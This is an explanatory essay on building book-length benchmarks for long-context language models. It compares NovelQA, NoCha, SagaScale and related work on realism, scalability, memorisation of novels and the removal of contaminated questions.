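# Building long-context benchmarks from whole books: realism, scale and the removal of memorised answers

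## What a book-length benchmark tests and which aims conflict

A long-context benchmark is a standard test of whether a language model can answer questions about a very long text. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text and then write replies to the text they are given. Testers often give the model a whole novel and a question, then compare its reply with an answer that the benchmark's builders wrote beforehand.

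Ideally, a book-length benchmark would use the kinds of questions real readers ask, its builders could add thousands of them at little cost, and no model could answer any of them from memory. Such a benchmark is hard to build because progress toward one of these aims tends to hinder another.

### How a model takes the test

Models read text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word on average. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presents NoCha, a benchmark built from 67 mostly recent novels that average 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens. Older classics are often longer. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 170,016 tokens for *Pride and Prejudice* and 808,272 for *Les Misérables*. Exact counts vary because different models split text differently.

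The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. For leading models of late 2026 it is about a million. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the openly downloadable GLM-5.3. A few models have larger windows, and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) advertises one of four million. The whole of *Les Misérables* therefore fits in the window of a current leading model, with room to spare.

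A model's advertised context window is a poor guide to what it can do with a long book. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 tokens upward. When they raised the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million, the average model's overall score fell by 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without its reasoning mode lost 60.5%. Some of the loss comes from window limits, because the testers cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model to accept, but models with million-token windows also scored lower.

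The usual way to find out is to ask a model questions about a book. Each question and its reference answer form a QA pair, and the reference answers together form the answer key. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) includes one question about what Clarissa repairs before the party in *Mrs Dalloway* and another about how many times Kitty has kissed Walter in *The Painted Veil*. The first can be answered from a single scene, but the second requires going through the whole novel. Researchers call the amount of a book needed to answer a question its evidence scope, and it affects scores. In NoCha, where models judge claims about a novel true or false, Karpinska and colleagues found an average accuracy of 59.8% on pairs of claims that a sentence or two could settle, against 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning over the entire book.

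Open-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when given the book or passages from it, and closed-book accuracy is the share it answers correctly without any of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% on SagaScale with the full novel and 10.4% with only the title and the question. The gap is this wide partly because Du and colleagues had already deleted the questions that Gemini answered from memory.

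A model can also work from extracts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the book for passages that resemble the question and gives the model only those. Du and colleagues split each novel into 512-token chunks and gave the model the three closest matches, about 1,500 tokens in total, or under 1% of a typical book in their collection. One well-chosen chunk is enough to answer the question about Clarissa's mending, but three are too few for the one about Kitty's kisses. In "agentic" RAG, the model writes its own search queries and repeats the search, here up to eight times. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1% with a single search and 60.6% with repeated searches, both well below its score with the whole text.

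Simple word-matching marks replies badly. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Allyson Kalia". A reply stating in a full sentence that Allyson Kalia is convicted of a murder is plainly right, but a standard word-overlap measure gives it 0.29 out of 1 because of the extra words. Most builders now use a model judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a verdict. When Du and colleagues marked 100 replies by hand, their verdicts agreed with those of their judge, GPT-4o, at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). High agreement doesn't show that the answer key is correct, and a judge that follows a wrong key will mark correct replies wrong.

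### Why novels, and how memory gets in

Novels are long, continuous and invented. Their continuity distinguishes them from the texts used in the older "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester hides a sentence in filler. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses needles such as a sentence giving a "special magic number", inserted into a collection of essays. Such needles are easier to spot because they are unrelated to the text around them. In a novel, a remark in chapter thirty may make sense only to someone who remembers chapter two.

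Using fiction is supposed to keep outside knowledge from helping a model answer questions. A model could answer a question about the Battle of Waterloo from history books, but how many children Dr Holmes has in *Mrs Dalloway* is a fact only within the novel, so the answer should have to come from the text.

That reasoning fails once the novel, or a good summary of it, was in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues regard this as inevitable for well-known novels, and they measured the effect. GPT-4, asked to write short answers, scored 34.3% on NovelQA without the books, nearly three quarters of the 46.9% it scored with them. The comparison somewhat understates how much the text helps, because many of the novels were longer than GPT-4's window of 128,000 tokens and the testers had to cut off their endings. Even so, 34.3% without the books is far too high for a test of reading.

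Models also memorise some parts of a book better than others. Wang and colleagues point out that films, reviews and fan works repeat the main plot and leave out minor details, so a model is more likely to have memorised who dies than how many candles stood on a table.

Contamination is training data that lets a model answer benchmark questions correctly without reading the book, and it has two forms with different remedies. Source exposure means that the training data included the book or summaries of it, such as a study guide to *Oliver Twist*. Item leakage means that it included the benchmark's own questions and answers, for example because developers collected a published benchmark file with other web data. A model trained on that file may give the expected answer even if it has learned little else about the book.

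Wang and colleagues keep the answer key private, which guards against models training on the answers but not against their having trained on the books. Karpinska and colleagues addressed both problems by choosing mainly books from 2023 and 2024 and withholding most of the dataset. Du and colleagues filtered out questions that models could answer from memory, but then published all their questions and answers, so any model whose developers gathered data afterwards may have trained on them.

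A closed-book test detects both forms but cannot distinguish them. A high open-book score is also weak evidence of memorisation. Li and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on NarrativeQA, an older set of questions about stories, and conclude that either the dataset or its texts were probably in the training data. They may well be right, but a model that read the stories very well would get the same score.

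### Three aims and an answer key

Realism means the questions are what a reader would ask about a text that people actually read. Scalability means the builders can add books and questions without a matching increase in human work. Freedom from contamination means a model cannot score from memory, whatever form the contamination takes.

Realistic, plentiful and unfamiliar questions are worth little if the reference answers are wrong, and errors in those answers lower the highest score a reader can expect. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) rechecked 70 of the 503 human-written questions in *LongBench v2* and found 68 completely correct. In SagaScale, where a model wrote the questions, Du and colleagues found 95 of 100 sampled question-answer pairs fully correct. If that sample is typical, a flawless reader would be marked down on about one question in twenty. With only 100 pairs sampled, the true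 share of correct pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

SagaScale attempts all three aims together. Du and colleagues collected 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, with a median length of 228,000 tokens. For each novel they took the page on Wikipedia or on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and kept the parts that summarise the story. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, then generated question-and-answer pairs from a piece of summary together with matching passages from the book. To check correctness, a model with web search looked up each pair and discarded those it could not confirm. A realism filter removed questions whose keywords drew very few Google results compared with the most popular question about the same book. Finally, a contamination filter removed every question that any of four leading models of 2025 answered correctly without the book. Of 11,584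 generated pairs, 1,124 remained. The design relies on the question-writing model having an outline of the plot, while the models under test have only the novel.

Realism conflicts with scalability mostly because of the labour involved. Bai and colleagues had people write 503 questions about documents the writers had read or used, which took more than two months and cost 100,000 yuan, or about 200 yuan a question. NoCha's 1,001 pairs of claims cost Karpinska and colleagues $3,330, less than half of the roughly $8,000 they spent on running the commercial models, so Du and colleagues' description of human annotation on this scale as often prohibitively costly is too strong as a general rule. Finding people who have read each book is the harder problem, and paying more only partly solves it.

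Having a model write the questions removes the labour but creates other problems. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write many of LaRA's questions from segments of about 10,000 tokens, because a model shown the full text tended to ask about its beginning and end. Questions written from one segment seldom require the rest of the book. Du and colleagues used plot summaries to give the question-writer a wider view, but a Wikipedia summary is among the texts a model is most likely to have memorised. The contamination filter removed most of the questions they discarded.

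Realism and freedom from contamination conflict more directly. Readers ask about the central events of famous books, which are discussed at length on websites that end up in training data. A filter that favours questions with many search results therefore tends to keep those that models can answer from memory, and a contamination filter then removes them. Applying both filters leaves a narrower set of questions than either would alone. The remaining questions are popular enough to pass for a reader's, but four models failed to answer them from memory.

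On their published methods and scores, six benchmarks compare as follows.

| Benchmark | Source | Realism | Scalability | Freedom from contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Hsieh and colleagues | Low: planted facts, word lists | High: a program generates tasks at any length | High for planted facts; lower where tasks reuse public question sets |
| LongBench v2 | Bai and colleagues | High: people ask about documents they have used | Low: written and reviewed by hand | Partial: GPT-4o scores 33.1% without the text; chance is 25% |
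| LaRA | Li and colleagues | Medium: natural texts, model-written questions | Medium: people tune the examples for each task | Partial: recent reports and papers; changed names in novels |
| NovelQA | Wang and colleagues | Fairly high: readers' questions, half from templates | Low: written by hand | Low for source exposure; private answer key |
| NoCha | Karpinska and colleagues | Medium: readers' claims to judge true or false | Low: written by hand | High in 2024; falls as models train on newer text |
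| SagaScale | Du and colleagues | Medium: search counts stand in for readers | High for generation; few questions survive | High at release: at most 11.7% closed-book; questions now public |

In their own comparison table, Du and colleagues give their benchmark, SagaScale, full marks for both realism and scalability, a combination no other benchmark in the table receives. The table has no column for contamination and omits NoCha. Favourable self-assessments like this are fairly common, and the comparison tables in *RULER* and *NovelQA* also give the authors' own benchmark a tick in every column that uses ticks.

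The meaning of "realistic" also varies from one table to the next. Hsieh and colleagues use it for benchmarks that people annotated, and call those generated by a program "synthetic". SagaScale would count as synthetic under this definition because its questions are machine-written, even though its novels are real. Du and colleagues call a benchmark realistic if it comes from naturally occurring data and reflects practical use, even if a machine wrote every question.

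## Choosing the books: old or new, famous or obscure, free or copyrighted

Benchmark builders choosing novels have to weigh each book's age, fame and copyright status. An old book isn't always famous or free to copy. George Orwell's *1984* is old and famous but still under copyright in the United States, while William Morris's *The Roots of the Mountains* is older and free to copy but seldom read.

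A novel whose copyright has expired is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it. Benchmark builders usually download such books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and can publish the full text with their questions so that others can rerun the test. Model developers can download the same files and train on them. Training data also includes the reviews, study guides and plot summaries that people have written about well-known classics over a century or more.

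Less of this material exists for recent novels, and a model can't have been trained on a novel that came out after its training ended. But this advantage fades as developers train new models on newer text, and nearly all recent novels are copyrighted, so builders can't share the text without permission. Builders can share obscure old novels freely, and models probably know less about their plots. But few people have read these novels, so it is hard to find annotators or to argue that real readers would ask the questions.

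### How three teams picked their novels

For NovelQA, Wang and colleagues used 65 public-domain novels and 24 copyrighted ones, buying e-books when necessary. They included copyrighted books because they wanted a range of periods and genres, and many newer popular novels are still in copyright. Each book had to be longer than 50,000 words. The annotators, mostly English literature students, worked on novels they already knew well. This kept the work manageable, but novels that literature students know well tend to be ones that people teach, review and summarise.

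Karpinska and colleagues also used books that people had already finished reading, but asked for recent ones. Their 23 annotators, 18 hired through the freelancing site Upwork, named books from 2023 and 2024. NoCha began with 33 books from 2023, 30 from 2024 and four classics. The books include Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* and Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect*. One is a collection of essays, although the rules required fiction.

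When readers supply the list of books, the mix of genres is left partly to chance, and genre affects scores. Six commercial models judged 56.4% of NoCha's pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and other invented worlds. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can fall back on general knowledge when a story is set in a realistic version of our world. They also note that the speculative novels were longer on average and that some kinds of book may lend themselves to harder claims. Whatever the reason, replacing ten fantasy novels with ten historical ones may well raise every model's score.

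Du and colleagues chose SagaScale's 103 books themselves, using four criteria. Each book had to be a fictional narrative, which they expected to reduce contamination, and a single unified work rather than an anthology of loosely related stories. It also had to be long, typically over 100,000 tokens, and have an informative entry on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike.

Evidence from NoCha supports the rule against anthologies. The benchmark contains four short-story collections, and Karpinska and colleagues tested models on the same claims with either the whole collection (about 129,000 tokens) or just the relevant story (about 21,000). Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. The other stories acted as filler, much like the essays in a needle-in-a-haystack test, and ignoring filler is a useful skill but a different one from connecting distant chapters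 of a book.

### How well models know particular books

Models have memorised much more of some books than of others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training, so copyright evidently doesn't keep a novel out of training data.

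The measurement starts with 50 tokens from a book. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, then moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation, all the way to the end of the book. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, P would be about 0.5%. A continuation counted as memorised if P was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie inside at least one memorised continuation.

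Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had a coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and almost zero for Graham Greene's *The Third Man*. Most of the 200 books were also near zero. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from all of Books3, so a low average is a poor guide to how much of any particular novel a model has memorised.

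Memorisation depends as much on the model as on the book. On *The Alchemist*, two models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had coverage of 3.9% and 5.8%, compared with 49% for Llama. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions typically memorised more than older ones. A builder who finds that one model hasn't memorised a novel therefore can't assume the same of its successor.

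These figures are probably too low. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, coverage rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. However, they had picked half of the 200 books by hand, some for their popularity, so the proportion of heavily memorised books in the sample can't be generalised to fiction as a whole.

Their check on the method is also the best evidence for using new novels. They ran the same calculation on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models, and found nothing memorised except copyright notices and popular quotations, even with longer prompts.

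However, a model may be able to answer questions about a novel's plot even if it can't recite the text. For example, training on twenty reviews of a thriller may be enough for it to name the murderer. Low coverage therefore doesn't make a book safe for a benchmark, and a builder still needs to test the model on the questions without the text, as a later section describes.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) writes that some commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text too. But Cooper, the lead author of the Books3 study, wrote this note mainly to warn against weak evidence. It criticises another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose headline figures for coverage of some books are 85–90%.

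Those figures include any run of five matching words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also revealed some of the wording, so a model could have assembled some matches from the prompt. In 24 of the paper's 243 results, reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single reply matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine. The paper doesn't report the same measurement for books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much apparent memorisation the method finds in books the models couldn't have memorised.

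Benchmark builders can use that control too. If models correctly answer a quarter of the questions about an old novel without being given the text, some of those answers may be lucky guesses or may follow from the wording of the question. Asking similar questions about a novel too new for the models to have seen, again without the text, would give a rough estimate of how many.

Memory can also affect results when the model does have the book. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 well-known public-domain books, five times from memory and five times from the full text. A model judge compared each summary from memory with each summary from the text, making 25 comparisons per book, and chose the more complete one. Scores ranged from −25, if the judge always chose the summary from the text, to 25, if it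 always chose the one from memory.

On average, summaries written from the text did better than those written from memory, whichever models wrote and judged them. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, those from memory did better on *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, scoring between 19 and 25. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, those from the text did better on both books. Summaries from memory also did better on *Ulysses* in most set-ups and on *The Count of Monte Cristo* in some.

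The result is less damning than it looks. The judges saw only the two summaries, so they could have rewarded a summary for an invented scene. Some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the full text were incomplete, which reflects a failure to handle a long text more than good recall of the book. Even so, a model that can produce a decent account of *Monte Cristo* without being given the text will probably draw on that knowledge when it has the text too. Fu and colleagues told the models not to use what they already knew, but that instruction is hard to enforce.

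### Why an encyclopedia entry selects famous books

SagaScale's English novels include eleven of those 25 books, among them *Pride and Prejudice*, *Dracula* and *Anna Karenina*. SagaScale also includes a twelfth, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, in Chinese.

Du and colleagues require each novel to have an informative encyclopedia entry because their question-writing model works from the entry's plot summary. Volunteers write long summaries of books that many people have read, so requiring a good entry is likely to select the novels that models know best. This requirement, their fourth criterion, therefore increases the contamination that their first, choosing fiction, is meant to reduce. Du and colleagues acknowledge that models have often seen both the novels and related online material in training.

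Famous books may keep fewer questions once memorised answers are removed. Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* and *Villette* are about equally long, but SagaScale has one question about *Jane Eyre* and 21 about *Villette*. The eleven English novels that Fu and colleagues also used have 5.9 questions each on average, against 8.3 for the other 66. The difference is modest, and fame isn't the only cause. *Across the Zodiac* and *The People of the Mist*, which few people now read, have one question each, perhaps because a thin encyclopedia entry gives the question-writer little material.

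Books with detailed entries yield many questions that models can already answer, but if an entry is too sparse, it yields few questions. A novel like *Villette* is suitable because it has enough readers to have a proper summary, but far fewer than *Jane Eyre*.

New novels could also meet the requirement. A book that wins a major prize may have a detailed entry soon after publication, and for a while neither the book nor the entry will be in any model's training data. Benchmark builders would have to collect such books quickly and replace them often.

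### Refusals and ageing

When Karpinska and colleagues tested models on recent novels, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned a "prohibited content" error for some of the books, and the researchers attributed this to copyright. Both models had context windows large enough for every book in NoCha. But they gave no verdict in about 48% of cases, which left scores on only 514 and 515 of the 1,001 pairs.

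Other models lost pairs because their context windows were too small for some of the books. GPT-4o, for example, could fit the books for only 617 pairs. Since each model had missed different books, a strict comparison of the six commercial models could use only 354 of the 1,001 pairs the team had paid for. The losses don't seem to have distorted the results much, as Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.1% on all the pairs it answered and 48.3% on the 354 common pairs.

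The refusals also depended on how much text the testers sent. Both Gemini models rejected two of the story collections when they were sent whole, but accepted the stories individually. By 2025 the problem seems to have eased, at least for better-known titles. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro whole novels, including copyrighted ones such as Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* series, and only 0.3% of its replies lacked an answer in the required form.

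The ageing of new books is harder to deal with. NoCha's books were new to the models of early 2024, but developers have since trained several generations of models on later data, which probably includes reviews and summaries of most of these books and perhaps the text of some.

Karpinska and colleagues foresaw this and promised to add new books. According to NoCha's website, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, they added 164 pairs from 13 books in November 2024, the only update listed there. They tested the new pairs only on models that had beaten chance on the original set, and only on the latest version in each family. A benchmark that depends on recent fiction needs a team willing to find and pay readers every year or so, which is hard for a university group to sustain once the paper is out.

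### What to publish and what to keep back

All three teams withhold the text of copyrighted novels. They differ over the questions and answers.

| | NovelQA | NoCha | SagaScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-domain novels | Published | Four classics, as a sample | Published |
| Copyrighted novels | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Questions or claims | Published | Sample only | Published |
| Answers | Withheld | Sample only | Published |

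Withholding the novels makes a test harder to repeat, even when the questions are public. In SagaScale, 184 of the 1,124 questions concern four modern Chinese works: the *Three-Body* series, Qian Zhongshu's *Fortress Besieged*, Jin Yong's *The Young Flying Fox* and Chen Zhongshi's *White Deer Plain*. Anyone using those questions has to find the texts themselves and may end up with a different edition. That won't matter for most questions, but a cut or revised scene can change the answer to a question about how many times something happens.

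Wang and colleagues deal with the missing texts by reporting two scores, one for the 1,640 questions about public-domain novels and one for all 2,305 questions. A developer who doesn't own the 24 copyrighted books can still get a score on 71% of the benchmark, but that part uses the novels that models are most likely to have seen in training.

Keeping a benchmark's answers private guards against models training on its questions and answers, but not against their training on the books themselves. The questions and answers can also still leak. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and because NovelQA's questions are published, anyone could have a strong model answer them and post the results.

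NoCha's fuller secrecy also stops developers from tuning a model to its claims, but it makes all testing depend on one team. Developers who want a score have to contact that team, which welcomes credits to pay for running the model, according to NoCha's site. If the team loses interest or runs out of money, new models won't be tested.

Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for mistakes either. One of the two sample questions that Du and colleagues print asks how Toad escapes after confessing to an engine driver. It is labelled *Oliver Twist*, but the scene is from *The Wind in the Willows*. The mistake may only be in the figure, and because the data is public, anyone can check whether it is also in the benchmark. With NoCha, a developer who suspects that a claim is wrongly marked has to trust the authors.

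Benchmark builders who add new books regularly could keep the current year's questions private and publish the old ones, with their answers, once newer novels had replaced them. By then the old questions would have lost most of their value as a test, but other researchers could still use them to judge how carefully the team works.

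## Writing the questions and checking the answers

Benchmark builders need questions about the chosen books and a reference answer to each question. People who have read the books can write both, but they work slowly and soon run out of good ideas about a given book. A language model is faster, but it tends to produce repetitive questions, each about a single scene, and some wrong answers.

### Questions written by readers

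For NovelQA, Wang and colleagues asked each annotator to write 20 to 30 questions about a novel they had read, and to give an answer and supporting evidence for each question. Half of the questions came from templates. The team had tested several models and found that they usually failed to combine information from different chapters and overlooked details that don't matter to the main theme. The team wrote more than ten templates to target these weaknesses, and annotators filled in names and events from their novels. For the other half, annotators asked any difficult question they liked.

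Templates produce hard questions quickly, but many of the questions are alike. Of NovelQA's 2,305 questions, 807 are "multi-hop", meaning the answer depends on more than one place in the book, and 463 of those ask how many times something happens. Karpinska and colleagues object that such counting doesn't require a model to reason about anything the text leaves implicit. That's fair, although a model that can't count how often something happens in a novel has still missed part of the book.

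Three of NovelQA's authors checked every question for factual errors, unclear wording and matters of opinion, and made sure that the set stayed hard for models. They kept 79.4%, so annotators must have written about 2,900 questions. Annotation cost around $3,500, or $1.52 for each question kept. Low local wages explain much of the low cost. Annotators wrote five or six questions an hour and earned $5.56 to $8.34 an hour, two to three times the local legal minimum of $2.78. At the $18 to $30 an hour that NoCha's annotators earned, each question would have cost $3 to $6 to write, not counting the cost of discarded questions.

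NoCha uses claims instead of questions. An annotator writes a true claim about the book, then a false one about the same event or character, and the model judges each claim separately. It gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

One pair of claims about *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect* shows why the claims in a pair should be marked together. The two claims concern whether the narrator hints early on at how the first victim will die. A model found the hints when it judged the true claim, but wrote that there were none when it judged the false one. Marking the claims separately would have given it half the credit, even though its answers contradicted each other.

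A model that answers "true" every time gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. GPT-4o judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, an average of 76.7%, but it got both right in only 55.8% of pairs. Pairing also helps reviewers, who can compare the two claims and notice when the false one might be true as well.

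A model can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. Three of NoCha's authors read the explanations that models gave for correct verdicts on seven books and found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, or $3.33 each. About $2,800 went on writing, and the rest paid annotators to check one sample and judge the evidence scope of another. About 30% of the pairs contain one claim that came from a model. Annotators learned the task by writing true counterparts to a model's false claims, and the team kept the good ones.

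The budget leaves out most of the labour. Two authors each spent about 160 hours corresponding with annotators and reviewing their work. Annotators wrote six to ten pairs an hour, so the writing took only 100 to 170 hours. The budget also excludes reading time. Karpinska and colleagues estimate that an average book takes at least eight to ten hours to read, or 540 to 670 hours for 67 books. Paying for that time at the annotators' hourly rates would have cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000, several times what the team spent on everything else.

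Both teams avoided this expense by recruiting people who had already read the books, but the supply of such people limits how far the method can grow. Paying one reader for more questions doesn't help much, because Karpinska and colleagues found that good pairs became significantly harder to write after the first 10 to 15 for a book. At 15 pairs a book, a benchmark of 10,000 pairs would need almost 670 recent novels and at least one available reader for each.

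Readers provide questions about the whole book. Annotators examined 121 of NoCha's claim pairs and judged that only 12.4% could be settled from a sentence or two, while 39.7% required a longer passage and 47.9% required reasoning over the entire novel.

### Why single passages produce narrow questions

The easiest way to automate question writing is to give a model a passage and ask for a question and an answer. Many of LaRA's 2,326 test cases come from such passages. A model that has only chapter two can't write a question about how a remark there explains something in chapter thirty, or tell whether a later chapter changes the answer. If the passage reports that a character has drowned, the model may write a question about the death without knowing that the character turns up alive 200 pages later.

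In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) make the same objection to working from excerpts, which they say rules out claims that need reasoning across the entire book. Du and colleagues also criticise LaRA's lack of variety, noting that over 75% of the questions in its reasoning task for the longest books start with "why".

LaRA includes some questions meant to be broader. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025), which reuses LaRA's data, describes four tasks. The location task requires precise information, the reasoning task requires inference or calculation, the comparison task requires combining several parts of the text, and the fourth tests for invented answers. Only the comparison task specifically targets information from different places.

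People also write narrow questions when they have the text in front of them. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) observed that a single sentence was enough to answer most questions in several earlier datasets. They suspected this was because annotators had written the questions while looking at the document.

The NarrativeQA dataset matches 1,567 books and film scripts with plot summaries from Wikipedia. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw only the summaries. Each worker wrote ten questions with answers, imagining a test for students who had read the story but not the summary. The annotation site stopped them from copying text.

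A typical summary had about 660 tokens and a typical story about 62,000, so two neighbouring sentences in a summary could describe events several chapters apart. Answering a question that linked them would require reading a large part of the book, even though the worker who wrote the question had read only a page or two of summary.

The method produced 46,765 question-answer pairs, about 30 for each story, and the workers didn't need to read the books. Kočiský and colleagues describe finding summaries as the bottleneck in adding more stories.

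### How SagaScale generates a question

SagaScale uses summaries in a similar way, but a model writes the questions and is also given passages from the novel. The process has five steps.

1. Software splits the novel's encyclopedia page into self-contained segments, such as the section headed "Synopsis".
2. A language model keeps a segment only if it is an objective summary of the story. It rejects segments with too much opinion, literary analysis or outside fact, such as the author's life or film adaptations, because nobody could answer questions about those from the novel.
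3. A model breaks the segment into short summaries of one or two sentences, each covering a specific part. These become search queries, since the whole segment is too long and varied to work as one.
4. For each query, software finds the three most similar passages in the novel.
5. DeepSeek-R1 receives those three passages together with the full segment and writes one question and its answer.

In the last step, the model must write a question that is only about the fiction, has a single objective answer, and requires information from several passages or from different parts of one passage. The answer must be a number, a name or a short phrase. If the model also receives pairs it wrote earlier, the new pair must be completely different, and the model can stop when it has nothing left to ask. The process yielded about 112 pairs per novel before filtering.

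The encyclopedia segment gives the question-writer an advantage over the models that later take the test. In *Great Expectations*, a boy called Pip steals food and a file for an escaped convict, and learns years later that the convict has been paying for his life as a gentleman. A model writing questions from the early scene alone could ask what Pip steals. If it also had a synopsis, it could ask what Pip's secret benefactor once made him steal. Both questions have the same answer, but the second requires a reader to connect the early scene with the much later revelation. The question-writer can get that connection from a paragraph of synopsis, but the model under test has to find it in about 250,000 tokens of text.

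This cleverly gets around the basic problem that a model can't be trusted to write a test it couldn't pass, but it doesn't guarantee broad questions. A question about two parts of the same passage satisfies the instructions, and no later step checks how much of the book is needed to answer each question.

The test results suggest that many of the questions can be answered from a few passages. GPT-4o answered 45.8% of them correctly from the three passages that a single search returned, but only 5.2% without any text. On the novels short enough for its context window, it scored 48.8% with three passages and 65.9% with the whole book.

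Passages helped far less on NoCha. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five excerpts that best matched each claim, about 1,400 words in total, and it judged 28.2% of pairs correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Given the whole book, it got 55.8% right. The comparison with SagaScale is rough because the two teams used different search methods, and because GPT-4o tended to call a claim false when the excerpts didn't support it, which made the whole pair wrong if the claim was true. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that NoCha's readers wrote more questions about the whole book than SagaScale's pipeline did.

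Model-written questions may also favour the model that wrote them, or others from the same developer. Karpinska and colleagues point to a benchmark written by GPT-4o, on which GPT-4o got one of the highest scores. SagaScale shows no sign of this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its questions but scored 40.3%, the lowest of any model tested with repeated searches. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the four models used in the contamination filter, which could hide a small advantage.

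### Summaries and labels made by models

SagaScale needs a good encyclopedia page for every novel. CLIPPER uses model-written summaries instead, so it could also work for books without one. Pham and colleagues developed CLIPPER mainly to produce training data, which a later section covers, but a benchmark builder could generate questions the same way.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had judged only 40.3% of NoCha's pairs correctly, so there was little reason to expect it to write reliable claims about a whole novel. When it was given entire books and asked for pairs of true and false claims with explanations, only 14 of 52 sampled claims were free of errors.

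To solve this, they compressed each book first. GPT-4o wrote a summary of the whole book, about 620 tokens long on average, and Claude wrote an outline of each chapter with a synopsis, five to seven main events and a list of characters. The outlines for a book came to about 8,700 tokens, a tenth of the book's length. Claude then wrote claims from the summary and outlines, without the original text. Some claims had to combine two or three events from at least two chapters, and others used a single chapter.

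Pham and colleagues checked samples from both methods by hand, using the same six books.

| Result | Claims from the full text (52) | Claims from outlines (66) |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claim or pair | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Claim gives away where to look | 15.4% | 0% |
| Claim repeats another | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| No error | 26.9% | 83.3% |

The improvement from 26.9% to 83.3% matters less for a benchmark than for training data. An explanation that cites the wrong chapter is a serious fault in training data, but it doesn't matter in a test that is scored only on the verdict. Invalid claims matter most for a benchmark. Each sample had six, and the small difference in their percentages could easily be due to chance.

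One possible reason is that the automatic check didn't use the book. GPT-4o compared each claim with the chapter outlines and removed 2.4% as invalid, but a claim that repeated an outline's mistake would pass. Outlines also leave things out. Pham and colleagues note that their outlines often lack the details that NoCha's human-written claims depend on.

The method costs about five cents a claim, compared with $1.70 for NoCha's human annotators. But models also repeat themselves, and the team had to discard 59.4% of Claude's claims as duplicates.

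Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, went further by using no fixed answer key. Their benchmark, TLDM, covers 40 public-domain novels, ten in each of four length bands from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. Models must summarise the story in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes.

To produce the reference answers, the testers give the same model one chapter at a time. Chapters average about 3,700 tokens, short enough for models to handle well. The testers join the chapter summaries, take the last location recorded for each character and add up the time estimates. They then score the model's answers from the whole novel against these reference answers, from 0 to 1.

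This method needs no annotators and works on any novel with clear chapters. It gives sensible results for summaries. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.80 and 0.82 in every length band, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 0.75 on the shortest novels to 0.30 on the longest. Randomly chosen pairs of answers scored 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.24 for DeepSeek V3.

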